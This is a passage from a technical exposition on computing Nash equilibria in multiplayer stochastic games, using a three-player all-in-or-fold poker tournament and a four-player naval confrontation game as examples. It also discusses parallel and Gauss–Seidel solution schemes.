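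Players can only fold or go all-in, betting all their chips. This restriction is plausible when the blinds are large compared with the stacks. Suppose a player with 1,000 chips raises to 400 when the big blind is 200, and an opponent then goes all-in. The player must add 600 chips to call, and the pot already holds 1,700. Calling is therefore worthwhile if the player has at least a 26% chance of winning. Almost any hand has that chance, so the small raise usually commits the player's whole stack.

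Suppose all three players have 4,500 chips. If everyone folds, the big blind collects 300 chips from the small blind, and after the roles rotate the next state is (4,200, 4,800, 4,500). If instead the button goes all-in, only the big blind calls, and the big blind wins, the button leaves with $20 and the other two have 9,300 and 4,200 chips. Once two players remain, the model ends the game and gives each a chance of first place equal to their share of the chips. Their payoffs are $30 plus $20 times that share, or $43.78 and $36.22.

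If everyone always folds, each player wins 300 chips as the big blind and loses them again as the small blind in the next hand. The tournament can then go on forever, so backward induction does not apply. The model also simplifies real tournaments in that the blinds never rise, there are no extra forced bets, and a coin flip settles any split pot that would not divide into multiples of 300 chips.

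### Private cards

Unlike the stage games in earlier sections, a poker hand involves private information. Each player receives two cards that the others cannot see, and if at least two players stay in, five shared cards decide who has the best hand. Before the shared cards appear, only the ranks of a player's two cards and whether their suits match are relevant, which leaves 169 different starting hands.

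A complete plan for the button is a choice to go all-in or fold with each of the 169 hands, so there are 2^169 plans, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰. The small blind needs one plan for when the button has gone all-in and another for when the button has folded, which gives 2^(2×169) combinations. The big blind can face three situations, which gives 2^(3×169) combinations.

Fictitious play does not have to list these plans. A player holds only one hand at a time and acts at most once before the next deal, so the choice made with one hand does not affect the payoff from another. For each hand, the program computes the expected payoffs of going all-in and folding against the others' average strategies, and picks the better action. A full best response takes 169 such comparisons for the button, 338 for the small blind and 507 for the big blind. The average strategies likewise need only one all-in probability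 for each hand in each situation.

The program needs the probability that each hand beats the others. When three players are all-in, there are 13 possible orders of finish, including ties. Ganzfried and Sandholm computed the probabilities of these orders for every combination of starting hands, which took a month on 16 processors even though they used the symmetry between suits. They only had to do this once, because every round of the algorithm used the same table of about 11 million numbers.

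Private cards do not complicate the outer loop, because players receive new ones in every hand and anything they infer about an opponent's cards becomes useless once the hand is over. Ganzfried (2020), in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information*, calls this local imperfect information. The value of a state therefore depends only on the stacks and seats, so the program can solve each state separately. The deviation check requires only an ordinary Markov decision process with 946 × 3 = 2,838 non-terminal states, one for each combination of stacks and seat.

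### The Independent Chip Model

The poker players' formula that supplies the starting values is called the Independent Chip Model (ICM). Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, trace it to a 1986 article by Mason Malmuth. The model sets a player's chance of finishing first equal to the player's share of all chips. Once the winner is fixed, it sets each remaining player's chance of finishing second equal to that player's share of the remaining chips. If player i has sᵢ of the S chips, then

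P(first) = sᵢ/S and P(second) = Σ (sⱼ/S) × sᵢ/(S − sⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other players j. With three players, the chance of finishing third is whatever is left. The following table applies the formula to a very uneven state and adds the values that Ganzfried and Sandholm later computed with VI-FP.

| Seat | Chips | First | Second | Third | ICM value | VI-FP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
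| Button | 300 | 2.2% | 22.9% | 74.8% | $22.96 | $25.45 |
| Small blind | 12,300 | 91.1% | 8.6% | 0.3% | $48.19 | $48.69 |
| Big blind | 900 | 6.7% | 68.5% | 24.8% | $28.85 | $25.86 |

ICM assigns the big blind a much higher value than the button because the big blind has three times as many chips. But the big blind must immediately put 600 of its 900 chips into the pot. If it folds, it has 300 left, the same as the button, and both players must bet their last chips as blinds in the next hand. Their prospects are therefore almost equal. Of all 2,838 values, ICM and VI-FP differ most on the big blind's value in this state.

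ICM also has a weakness unrelated to seats. In a fair game, a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips, but ICM's rule for second place is only an approximation. Diaconis and Ethier tested it on a simple game in which two randomly chosen players flip a coin for one chip in each round. With stacks of 1, 1 and 48, the player with 48 chips drops out first with probability about 0.00007. ICM gives 0.0008, about eleven times the true value.

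*Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) compared ICM's predictions with the results of 1,504 real tournament situations with at most ten players left. On average, the players with the largest stacks won 0.56% of the prize money more than ICM predicted, and those with the smallest stacks won 0.44% less. Better players may tend to have more chips, so the formula is not necessarily the cause of these gaps.

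ICM only has to give the algorithm a reasonable first guess of the values in states with three players. Its values add up to the prize money in every state, unlike the initial values of $100 per player that made VI-FP stop with the players folding endlessly.

### The 2008 computation

VI-FP ran for 21 rounds of several hours each. At first, the inner loop stopped when no player could gain more than $0.01 in the stage game, which usually took fewer than 100 iterations of fictitious play. Ganzfried and Sandholm later lowered this tolerance to $0.001, which took several hundred iterations. The outer loop stopped when no value changed by more than $0.05. The final values differed from ICM by $0.37 on average.

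VI-FP can stop at strategies that are not an equilibrium, so in 2009 Ganzfried and Sandholm ran the deviation check on its result. Policy iteration finished in two iterations. No player could gain more than $0.049 by deviating, from any starting stacks and in any seat, which is less than 0.5% of the $10 entry fee and about 0.1% of the first prize.

The strategies also show how much the continuation values affect play. Ganzfried and Sandholm solved the same hand as a cash game, in which each chip is worth a dollar and there are no later hands. The table gives the probability of going all-in when every player has 4,500 chips.

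| Player and situation | Tournament | Cash game |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Small blind, button all-in | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Small blind, button folded | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Big blind, only button all-in | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Big blind, only small blind all-in | 27.3% | 46.6% |
| Big blind, both others all-in | 2.1% | 19.7% |

Players make the first all-in bet about equally often in both games, but they call one much less often in the tournament. For example, when the button goes all-in and the small blind folds, the big blind must add 3,900 chips to call and can win a pot of 9,300. In the cash game, calling is therefore better than folding if the chance of winning is above 42%. In the tournament, a winning call is worth $43.78 and a losing one $20, while folding leaves the big blind with 3,900 chips, worth $31.90 according to ICM. Calling is then better only if the chance of winning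 is above 50%.

The best hands to go all-in with also vary from state to state. With equal stacks, a small blind facing only the big blind usually goes all-in with a five and a two of the same suit, and almost always folds a queen and a five of different suits. With stacks of 3,300, 1,500 and 8,700, the player does the opposite. A fixed ranking of hands therefore could not replace solving each state.

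### The three algorithms compared

In 2009, Ganzfried and Sandholm ran all three algorithms on sixteen 3 GHz processors and applied the deviation check after every round of the outer loop. They stopped VI-FP and PI-FP when ε, the most any player could gain by deviating, fell below $0.05.

| Algorithm | Time per round | Time to reach ε = $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| PI-FP | about 2 hours | shortest |
| VI-FP | about 2 hours | almost three times as long as PI-FP |
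| FP-MDP | about 40 minutes | not reached in 20 hours |

A round of VI-FP takes about as long as a round of PI-FP, so the difference between them comes from the number of rounds. This is expected, because local updates look only one hand ahead. FP-MDP had time for about 30 rounds, so each early response to poor strategies still made up about a thirtieth of the average. The comparison covers only one game and one set of starting values, and the ranking could differ with others.

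Neither loop was guaranteed to converge, but fictitious play converged in every round of every algorithm that used it to solve the stage games. The 2008 computation alone included almost 20,000 of these games, although they were too similar to count as independent tests. The outer loops of VI-FP and PI-FP also reached the target. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest that poker tournaments may belong to a wider class of games on which fictitious play always converges, but they do not identify that class.

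The private cards may be part of the explanation. In the price-war game, a tiny change in the values can make both firms switch from undercutting to holding. In poker, such a change affects only the few hands with which a player is almost indifferent, so the overall probability of going all-in changes little. The updated values should then change gradually from round to round, which makes cycles like those in the two-state game less likely, though nobody has proved that this is enough for convergence.

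### What the deviation check covers

The limit of $0.049 applies to every strategy in the model, including strategies that change play in many hands. It does not cover two players who work together. It also does not cover a player who makes a smaller raise or calls without going all-in, because the model has no such actions. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjecture that their strategies are also close to an equilibrium of the full tournament.

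A stronger result is known for two players. In *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) computed an all-in-or-fold strategy that guarantees its winning chance even against an opponent who may bet any amount. They proved that no strategy could guarantee a winning chance more than 1.4 percentage points higher. They ran value iteration twice, starting with all winning chances at 0 in one run and at 1 in the other, until the two runs almost agreed. The true values lie between the results of the two runs. This approach does not work for three players, because the game may not have a single true value.

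Miltersen and Sørensen also found that a player's chance of winning is close to the player's share of the chips, and the larger model bases its two-player payoffs on this result. However, their tournament had the same blinds but only 8,000 chips, so the smaller stack was at most 4,000 chips, which is less than seven big blinds. Once two players remain in the three-player tournament, the smaller stack can reach 6,600 chips, or eleven big blinds, and all-in-or-fold play is less clearly suitable for stacks of that size.

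Errors in these payoffs could change the result by more than the reported gain of $0.049. First and second prize differ by $20, so an error of one percentage point in a winning chance changes the payoff by $0.20. If the two-player payoffs are wrong by at most e, the expected payoff of any strategy is also wrong by at most e, and the gain from switching strategies is wrong by at most 2e. With errors of up to $0.20, a player might therefore gain as much as $0.45 by switching, which is nine times the reported figure but still less than 1% of the first prize.

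### A second computation

*ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (Li and Huang, 2026) ran VI-FP again on the same 946 states, with prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. These prizes create the same incentives as those in the earlier version, as long as the tournament ends. In the earlier version, each of the last three players is sure of $20, and the remaining $40 is split into $30 for first place and $10 for second, the same three-to-one ratio. Multiplying an amount in the new version by 40 and dividing by one million therefore converts it to the earlier scale.

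The two computations give similar results. Li and Huang's values differ from ICM by $9,036 on average, which converts to $0.36, compared with $0.37 in 2008. Their largest gain from deviating is $364.68, or about $0.015, but they allowed deviation in only one hand. Without discounting, small gains in single hands could add up over a whole tournament, so this test is weaker than the one from 2009.

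Li and Huang also measured how much the outer loop improves play. They compared the final strategies with those from VI-FP's first round, which are optimal when ICM supplies the continuation values. They tested each set with one player at a time, while the other two players used the final strategies. The player earned $214 more per hand on average with the final strategies, or less than one cent on the 2008 scale. The final strategies did better in 2,433 of the 2,838 combinations of stacks and seat.

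Some advantage was almost certain, because the final strategies are nearly best responses to each other, but its size varied greatly. The largest was $36,944, or about $1.48 on the 2008 scale, and the average was almost five times higher in the quarter of states with the most uneven stacks than in the quarter with the most even ones. Li and Huang also scored the same strategies with five other sets of values, which VI-FP had computed from different starting values. The average advantage was then between 1.00 and 1.13 times as large. This suggests that the starting values have little effect on the result, although such runs could all miss the same unstable equilibria.

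## A four-player naval game, with and without private information

Ganzfried and colleagues ran VI-FP and PI-FP on a four-player naval game. Unlike the poker tournament, this game cannot go on forever, because every move brings it closer to a forced end. Backward induction could therefore solve it without an outer loop, which makes the results easier to judge. In a later variant, each player has private information that lasts for the whole game.

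### The game

The game is set in the South China Sea, where a blue ship wants to sail freely and three red vessels (a warship, a security vessel and an auxiliary vessel) try to stop it. The numbers in the model come from discussions with a domain expert. All players act at the same time, and each has between seven and ten actions. In the published list, each red vessel has seven actions and the blue ship has nine, which gives 9 × 7³ = 3,087 joint actions in each state.

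Each action has a hostility level and a chance of immediately winning the confrontation. Some red actions are less likely to succeed if the blue ship chooses an action that counters them. The following table gives examples.

| Action | Hostility | Chance of success if countered | Chance if not countered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship shoulders the blue ship | 25 | 15% | 30% |
| Warship's strongest action | 100 | 45% | 45% |
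| Security vessel moves around the stern | 15 | 5% | 15% |
| Security vessel's strongest action | 100 | 25% | 25% |
| Auxiliary vessel's strongest action | 100 | 15% | 15% |

The blue ship has a 10% chance of success if it continues on its course, which adds little hostility. Its two strongest actions each add 100 to hostility. One has a 55% chance of success against the warship, and the other has a 90% chance against the other two vessels.

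If blue wins, it receives 100 and each red player receives −100. If red wins, blue receives −100 and each red player receives 100. If neither side wins, the hostility levels of the four actions are added to a running total and the players choose again. Once the total reaches 300, open fighting breaks out and every player receives −200. The running total is the state, so there are 300 states in which the players act, from 0 to 299.

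The three red players always receive the same payoff, but they choose their actions independently. If a single player controlled all three vessels, the game would have two players but would not be zero-sum, because both sides lose 200 when fighting breaks out. Shapley's convergence proof therefore would not cover even the merged game, which Ganzfried and colleagues describe as zero-sum and much easier to solve.

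The state also leaves out some of the rules. For example, the warship may contact the blue ship by radio only once, and the blue ship may speed up only twice. The hostility total does not show how many times a player has used these actions, so strategies that depend only on this total cannot enforce the limits.

### Results over 25 rounds

Ganzfried and colleagues ran VI-FP and several variants of PI-FP for 25 rounds and used the deviation check to compute ε after each round. VI-FP did not converge, but every variant of PI-FP reached a low ε. The variant with 1,000 iterations of fictitious play per stage game reached about 0.25, and the best variant reached about 0.01. Both are small for payoffs that range from −200 to 100. However, ε did not fall steadily, rising above 20 in round 6 and above 25 in round 13.

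These jumps could occur because the algorithm solves the stage game at hostility 0 using values from the previous round. The players at hostility 0 are therefore responding to how the players behaved at later states in that previous round. If fictitious play now selects a different equilibrium at one of those states, they are responding to behaviour that no longer occurs.

Another version of the paper reports a 15-round comparison in which VI-FP did better. The table shows ε for some of the rounds. The number after each algorithm's name is the number of fictitious play iterations per stage game.

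| Algorithm | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FP, 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| PI-FP, 25,000 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| PI-FP, 50,000 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 13.540 | 27.988 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| VI-FP, 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.464 | 13.538 | 33.454 | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

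With 10,000 iterations, VI-FP finished with a lower ε than PI-FP, although its ε had jumped to 33 during the run. Ganzfried and colleagues conclude that more iterations of fictitious play usually improve PI-FP but can cause large fluctuations, as in the run with 50,000 iterations.

Another possible explanation for that run is that it used local updates by mistake. Its ε and VI-FP's both jump to about 13.54 in round 3 and to around 30 in round 5. In the other rounds shown, its ε is about a fifth of VI-FP's, which five times as many iterations could produce. If the run did use local updates, all the large jumps in this comparison came from local updates. However, PI-FP also had jumps in the 25-round comparison, so jumps can also occur with global updates.

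### Why one round was almost enough

Ganzfried and colleagues were surprised that ε was already very low after the first round, when the continuation values were still zero everywhere and so the strategies did not depend on what would happen later.

In the first column of the table, raising the number of iterations from 10,000 to 50,000 divides ε by about five. Fictitious play behaves this way once every player has settled on a single best action, as in the tests on one-shot games, so the same may have happened here. That would also explain why returning the best iteration of fictitious play, instead of the last, made almost no difference.

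All four players may have settled on actions with a hostility of 100. These actions have the highest chances of success, and when the continuation values are zero, raising hostility does a player no harm as long as the total stays below 300. If everyone uses them, the total reaches 400 and the game ends after one period. No player can prevent this alone, because the other three actions already add up to 300. Each player then does best by maximising the chance of winning immediately, so the 100-point actions are best responses to each other, whatever the continuation values are.

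This is a conjecture about what the program found, but it shows why a low ε might be weak evidence that the strategies are good in every state. The check measures only what a player can gain when play starts at hostility 0. If the game ends after one period no matter what any one player does, the strategies at the other 299 states have no effect on ε and could be very poor even when ε is low.

Even under less aggressive play, some states cannot be reached from a starting total of 0. Every action in the published list adds at least 1 point, so the four players together add at least 4, and the total is never 1, 2 or 3.

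### Rising hostility and the number of rounds

Every action has positive hostility, so the total rises in every period and no state can occur twice. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that backward induction applies here. It requires solving 300 stage games, from hostility 299 down to 0, compared with 7,500 in 25 rounds of VI-FP or PI-FP.

Backward induction would also avoid the jumps, because it solves each state only once. The remaining error would come from fictitious play and would stay within the bound given earlier for games without cycles.

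Ganzfried and colleagues use the outer loop because they want a method that also works when some actions leave hostility unchanged or reduce it. In such a game, play could return to an earlier state, and backward induction would fail. They leave experiments on such games to future work, so the naval results do not show how well the outer loop performs when states can repeat.

The short duration also makes the global updates simpler than in the poker tournament. Play must end, so the linear system for the values has exactly one solution whatever strategies the players use. The theorem that if PI-FP converges, it converges to an equilibrium still holds despite the negative payoffs, because its proof for undiscounted games needs non-negative values only to handle play that might never end.

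The game's maximum length matters for interpreting the failure of VI-FP. Ganzfried's *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* reports a maximum depth of 13 periods for a version with private information and a threshold of 100. Scaling this in proportion to the threshold gives about 39 periods for a threshold of 300. The action list is consistent with this estimate, since each player's mildest listed action adds only 1 to 3 points, apart from an extra amount that depends on lanes.

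On this estimate, VI-FP could need about 39 rounds to compute correct values for every state, and the values at the start of the game would be the last to become correct. Even if fictitious play solved every stage game exactly, 25 rounds would guarantee correct values only where hostility is above about 110.

Until then, the starting values of zero can distort the strategies. After 25 rounds, the value at hostility 0 comes from a game that stops after 25 periods and pays everyone 0 if nothing has been decided. Hostility could have reached only about 190 by then. Cautious play could therefore appear to end with a payoff of 0, although players in the real game would still have to continue towards the threshold and a possible loss of 200. VI-FP may have failed to converge because it stopped too early rather than because its values were cycling.

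This is an inference from the length of the game, and there are reasons to doubt it. Very long games are probably rare. If each period had a 10% chance of producing a winner, only about 7% of games would last longer than 25 periods. An error of 200 in those games would still change the expected payoff by about 14, but the effect would be much smaller if players won more quickly. In the 15-round comparison, VI-FP's ε was also at most 0.022 in every reported round from round 8 onwards, long before round 39.

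PI-FP has the same worst-case limit of about 39 rounds, because the strategies at a state may be wrong until those at all later states are right. But it could get close to an equilibrium sooner, because a global update carries the loss at the threshold back to every state at once, while a local update carries it back only one period. Running VI-FP for 50 rounds would show whether it only needed more time.

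### Private strengths

Ganzfried later added private information to the game. Each player has a strength of 1 or 2, with equal probability, and only that player knows which. The strengths stay the same throughout the game and affect the chances of success. If the blue ship has strength b and the red vessel has strength r, a blue success probability of p becomes

p^(r/b).

For example, a probability of 10% rises to 32% if the blue ship is strong and the red ship is weak, and falls to 1% if the blue ship is weak and the red ship is strong.

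Private information lasts for only one hand in the poker tournament, but in the naval game a player's action at one state can reveal a strength that still matters at the next. Ganzfried calls this persistent imperfect information.

Suppose the blue ship is weak, and a strong warship shoulders it with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.2. If the warship shoulders, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is strong from 50% to 75%. Whether the game continues is also informative, because shouldering without a counter succeeds with probability 55% for a strong warship and 30% for a weak one. If it fails, the probability that the warship is strong falls to 66%, ignoring the other vessels.

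The beliefs at a state therefore depend on the strategies at earlier states, and the continuation values depend on the strategies at later ones. Backward induction can no longer solve the game in one pass, because it reaches each state before it has the earlier strategies that determine the beliefs there. A single forward pass doesn't work either, because it reaches each state before it has the continuation values.

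Ganzfried's algorithm, Sequential Topological PI-FP, passes forward through the states and repeats the pass until a stopping condition is met:

1. Start with a guess for the values, such as zero.
2. Go through the states in order of hostility, from 0 upwards. At each state, use Bayes' rule to compute the beliefs from the new strategies at the earlier states, and then solve the stage game by fictitious play.
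3. Recompute all values with a global update, using the new strategies and beliefs.
4. Return to step 2.

The beliefs in each pass are consistent with the new strategies, and only the continuation values come from the previous round. If a program solved all the states independently, it would also have to take the beliefs from the previous round. Ganzfried expects this to give poor results.

A second variant of the algorithm keeps a separate value for each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of strengths, since the prospects at a given hostility level depend on who is strong. With four players and 300 states, it stores 19,200 values instead of 1,200. A round still took only about 23 minutes instead of 20, because most of the computation went into solving the stage games.

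Both variants keep only one set of beliefs per state. The players can reach a hostility of 40 through one aggressive period or several calm ones, and these histories may be evidence of different strengths. The algorithm averages over them and returns strategies that depend only on the current hostility and the player's own strength.

### Why the deviation check becomes harder

When strengths are private, the other players' actions depend on information that a deviating player lacks. The deviating player then faces a partially observable Markov decision process instead of the ordinary one in the deviation check, and the best action depends on the hostility total and on beliefs about the three opponents. These beliefs are probabilities, so they can take infinitely many values, and they change as the game goes on. The player may also choose an action partly to learn about the opponents. Finding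 an optimal policy for such a process over a fixed number of periods is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Ganzfried instead uses a recursive search. For a given strength, state and set of beliefs, the program tries each of the player's actions. It finds the states that could follow, updates the beliefs for each one, and calls itself with one fewer period remaining. The search starts with a short horizon and lengthens it until the value appears to stop changing. To save time, it ignores transitions with a probability below about 0.01.

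The search takes much longer when the opponents randomise more, because more sequences of states are possible. With a threshold of 300, the search finished for the strategies from the first few rounds but took too long for later ones. The revised version of the paper therefore reports results for a threshold of 150.

| Version of the paper | Threshold | Fictitious play iterations | ε with one value per state | ε with values for each combination of strengths |
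|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 5,000 | 16.99 | 7.87 |
| Revised | 150 | 10,000 | 5.47 | 0.90 |

The first version gives figures for strategies from the first several rounds, and the revised version for strategies after ten rounds. The game, the number of rounds and the number of iterations all changed, so the fall from 7.87 to 0.90 does not show that the method would do as well on the original game. Comparing the two variants within each version is more informative. Storing separate values for each combination of strengths reduced ε by more than half in the first version and by more than four fifths in the revised one.

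The average payoffs in the revised version also show how often each outcome occurs. With the better variant, the blue player receives −92.84 and each red player receives 9.68. The blue payoff and one red payoff add up to zero if either side wins, and to −400 if fighting breaks out. Their averages add up to −83.16, so about 21% of games end in fighting. The difference between the two averages implies that red wins about 65% of games and blue about 14%.

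All three red players have the same average payoff because the rules make them win and lose together. Their payoffs differ only when we condition on a particular player's strength. The warship's strength matters most, with an average payoff of −20.95 when it is weak and 40.31 when it is strong.

### How reliable the reported gains are

The value of 0.90 is less certain than the figures for the game without private information. Ganzfried later noted that the rule for ending the search is unsound, because a value can stay the same over several horizons and then change again. The program also ignores unlikely transitions and divides by the total probability of the outcomes it keeps, which can make the value too high or too low.

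The published results contain a sign of such errors. In the revised version, the strong auxiliary vessel receives 21.87 with the computed strategy but only 21.37 with its supposed best response. A best response can't do worse than the current strategy, because the player can always keep that strategy. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and the discrepancy of 0.51 is more than half of the reported ε.

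Averaging over strengths also hides part of the possible gain from deviating. The reported gain is 1.41 for the weak auxiliary vessel and an impossible −0.51 for the strong one. The comparison between players uses their average, 0.45. But players know their own strength when they act, so the relevant gain for a weak player is 1.41.

Ganzfried expects ε to fall quickly to zero with more rounds, even in larger games, but the form of the strategies may prevent this. The computed strategies use only the current hostility total and the player's own strength, whereas the search for a best response allows the deviating player to use the full history of play to judge the opponents' strengths. If this history helps, a player will still be able to gain by deviating, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

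## Solving the states in parallel

The poker and naval programs spent most of their time in the inner loop, solving stage games. Many processor cores can share this work, because the stage games within a round can be solved independently.

### Why the states separate

In VI-FP, the payoffs of every stage game come from the rewards, the transition probabilities and the previous round's values, none of which change while the inner loop runs. Each core can therefore take the table of old values and a list of states, solve those states' games without communicating with the other cores, and return the strategies and new values. In the poker tournament, the table has only 2,838 entries, so sending it takes almost no time compared with a round of about two hours. The inner loop of PI-FP can be split across cores in the same way.

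Suppose that all |S| stage games take equally long and that there are d cores. The busiest core solves ⌈|S|/d⌉ games, where the brackets mean rounding up. The speed-up over a single core is then

|S| / ⌈|S|/d⌉.

Dividing 946 states among 16 cores gives each core 59 games, with two left over. Two cores have to solve a 60th game while the other 14 are idle, so the speed-up is 946/60, or about 15.8. The uneven split matters more when there are almost as many cores as states. A round takes as long with 945 cores as with 473, because at least one core still has to solve two games. With 946 cores, a round takes as long as one stage game, and further cores help only if several of them can work on the same game.

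Splitting fictitious play for a single game across cores is difficult, because each iteration needs the averages from the one before. Cores could compute the payoffs of different actions within an iteration, but they would have to exchange results thousands of times per game. Runs from different starting points are easier to divide because they are independent. Twenty starts for each of 946 states make 18,920 separate jobs.

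### What lowers the speed-up

Part of a round may not divide among cores. If a fraction p of the one-core running time divides perfectly and the rest not at all, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/d).

If the value update takes 1% of a round on one core, 16 cores make the round 13.9 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast. If the update takes 5%, these figures fall to 9.1 and 20.

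Local updates avoid most of this loss, since each core can compute the new values of its own states. A global update solves a linear system that connects all the states. The standard direct method takes about ⅔m³ arithmetic operations for m unknowns, or about 15 billion for the poker tournament's 2,838 unknowns. A 3 GHz processor can do this within about a minute. With ten times as many states, this step would take 1,000 times as long, while solving the stage games would take only ten times as long. A program for a very large game would have to exploit the zeros in the transition matrix, or replace the direct method with repeated local updates, which the cores can share, while holding the strategies fixed.

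Uneven solving times also leave cores idle. Suppose 945 of the 946 games take one minute each and the other takes 30. If each of 16 cores receives a fixed list of states, the core with the long game may need 89 minutes, while the others finish in about an hour. If the program starts with the long game and gives each core a new game whenever it becomes free, the round takes 61 minutes. The program can use solving times from the previous round to choose which games to start first.

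Ganzfried and colleagues suggest running fictitious play for a fixed number of iterations, which makes the cores' running times more equal. But easy games then get more iterations than they need, and hard ones may get too few.

Memory is also a limit, because each core needs the payoff table of the game it is solving. In the naval game this table has 3,087 × 4 = 12,348 payoffs and takes up about 100 kilobytes. With eight players and ten actions each, it would have 800 million payoffs and take up 6.4 gigabytes, so 16 cores would need more than 100 gigabytes. Looking up numbers can also take longer than calculating with them. In the 2008 poker program, the table of card probabilities would have had about 63 million entries, and Ganzfried and Sandholm found that reading them made the program too slow. They reduced the table to about 11 million entries by storing each combination of three hands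 only once, regardless of which player held which hand.

### The evidence from the poker and naval programs

Ganzfried and colleagues argue that dividing the states among d cores makes the algorithm about d times as fast, because solving the stage games is the bottleneck. They ran their naval experiments on six cores of a laptop. With 300 states, each core has 50 games to solve, so the ideal speed-up is six. The argument is plausible for this game, where all stage games have the same size and most runs used a fixed number of iterations. But the paper gives no running times for different numbers of cores, so the experiments do not test it.

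The paper also presents its method as the first parallel algorithm for multiplayer stochastic games and states that the earlier versions of VI-FP and PI-FP used a single core. This conflicts with the 2009 poker paper, in which Ganzfried and Sandholm give the running times of all three algorithms "using 16 3GHz processors" but do not explain how the processors divided the work. The 2008 paper does not resolve the conflict, because it mentions 16 processors only for the month-long computation of the card probabilities and does not say how many were used for the 21 rounds of VI-FP. The most direct reading of the 2009 paper is that its equilibrium computations were already parallel.

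The claim to be first is also doubtful because Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, had already solved a game with three firms on 8,000 cores. Unlike VI-FP, their method approximates the payoffs of all equilibria in which players do not randomise, including those in which players must remember past play.

### Updating the states in sequence

VI-FP replaces all the values together at the end of a round, which numerical analysts call a Jacobi scheme. A Gauss–Seidel scheme goes through the states in order and replaces each state's values immediately, so later states in the same round use the new values. Both schemes have the same fixed points.

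In the three-player example with states A and B, the updates are V_A = 1 + 0.9V_B and V_B = 0.9V_A. The Jacobi scheme multiplies the largest error by 0.9 per round and takes 60 rounds to bring both values within 0.01 of the limit. Gauss–Seidel updates A first and uses the new V_A for B, which multiplies the error by 0.81 per round and reduces the number of rounds to 30, but it must solve the two states' games one after the other. One core running Gauss–Seidel therefore takes the time of 60 games, the same as two cores running Jacobi, so the second core saves no time.

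Kushner proves in *The Gauss-Seidel Numerical Procedure for Markov Stochastic Games* that the Gauss–Seidel scheme converges in discounted two-player zero-sum games. To see why, suppose no old value is wrong by more than e. The first state's new value is then wrong by at most γe. The second state's game is solved using this value and old ones, all within e of the truth, so its new value is also wrong by at most γe, and the same holds for every later state.

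Kushner notes that Gauss–Seidel is generally faster than Jacobi and that the order of the states affects its speed. If play tends towards an end state, the states closest to it should come first. Otherwise, programs often reverse the order from one round to the next. When players care about long-run average payoffs, Gauss–Seidel can fail under conditions that are enough for Jacobi to work, so Kushner's proof for that case needs an extra assumption.

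Economists use both schemes. Pakes and McGuire's algorithm is a Jacobi scheme, while Doraszelski and Judd (2012) compute the new values and investments of all firms at one state and replace the old ones before moving to the next state.

The Gauss–Seidel scheme does not prevent cycles in general-sum games. It cycles on the same two-state game as VI-FP if the values start at zero and the program always updates state 1 before state 2. From round 6 on, both players repeat a three-round pattern forever, sending in one round and keeping in the next two.

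Under Jacobi with starting values of zero, the values after round t are those of a game with t periods. Gauss–Seidel mixes values from games of different lengths, so the guarantee for FiniteVI does not directly apply, and neither does the method of turning a cycle of strategies into a cyclic equilibrium.

A program can combine the two schemes by having each core run Gauss–Seidel on its own list of states and use the other cores' values from the previous round. The convergence argument for zero-sum games still holds, because every value a core uses is within e of the true value.

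### Asynchronous updates

Cores can update states asynchronously, without waiting for each other at the end of a round. Each core repeatedly picks a state, reads the latest values available to it, solves the stage game and stores the result. Some of the values it reads may be several updates old.

In discounted zero-sum games, this still converges if the cores keep returning to every state and eventually stop using each old value. Suppose all the values in use are within e of their correct values. Every new value is then within γe. Once the cores have updated every state and stopped using the earlier values, all values in use are within γe, and the argument repeats. The same argument covers one-player games and the security-level update, because both updates are contractions. For global updates, Bertsekas's 2021 paper gives a modified policy iteration for zero-sum games that converges even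 if the processors work asynchronously on separate parts of the state space.

General-sum games have no such guarantee, and the timing of the cores can affect the result. In the price-war game, a small difference in the starting value determines which equilibrium VI-FP reaches. In a larger game, a small difference in when a core finishes could do the same, so two runs of the same program could return different equilibria. A Jacobi scheme avoids this problem if the inner loop is deterministic, because the values do not depend on the order in which the cores finish.

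### Ordering the states in games without cycles

If no state can occur twice, the best order is backwards from the end of the game. A single Gauss–Seidel round in this order is backward induction, so it makes all the values correct if the inner loop solves the games exactly. But this order limits how many cores can work at the same time, since each state's game can be solved only after those of all the states that can follow it.

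In the naval game, the mildest listed actions of the four players together add at least 7 points of hostility, so any seven consecutive levels are independent of each other. Seven cores can solve levels 293 to 299 together, then levels 286 to 292, and so on, which takes 43 steps. On the same seven cores, 25 rounds of PI-FP take 25 × 43 = 1,075 steps. With 300 cores, each round of PI-FP takes one step, so 25 rounds would take 25 steps, while backward induction would still need 43. However, PI-FP would solve 25 times as many games, and its values might still be inaccurate. With persistent private information, neither calculation applies, because the beliefs at a state depend on the strategies at earlier states.

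Kurz, Judd and Lazarus (2022), in *Dynamic Games and HTCondor*, use backward induction on much larger games, with access to a cluster of more than 20,000 cores. In one of their models, four oil producers each have 100 possible levels of reserves, which gives 100 million states. No state can recur because reserves never increase. Solving each state takes a tenth of a second, so one core would need about 116 days to solve them all.

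Kurz and colleagues group the states into batches because starting a separate job for every state would waste time. A simple schedule runs the batches in blocks and waits for the slowest job in each block before starting the next block. Starting each job as soon as the results it needs are ready made the computation six times as fast.

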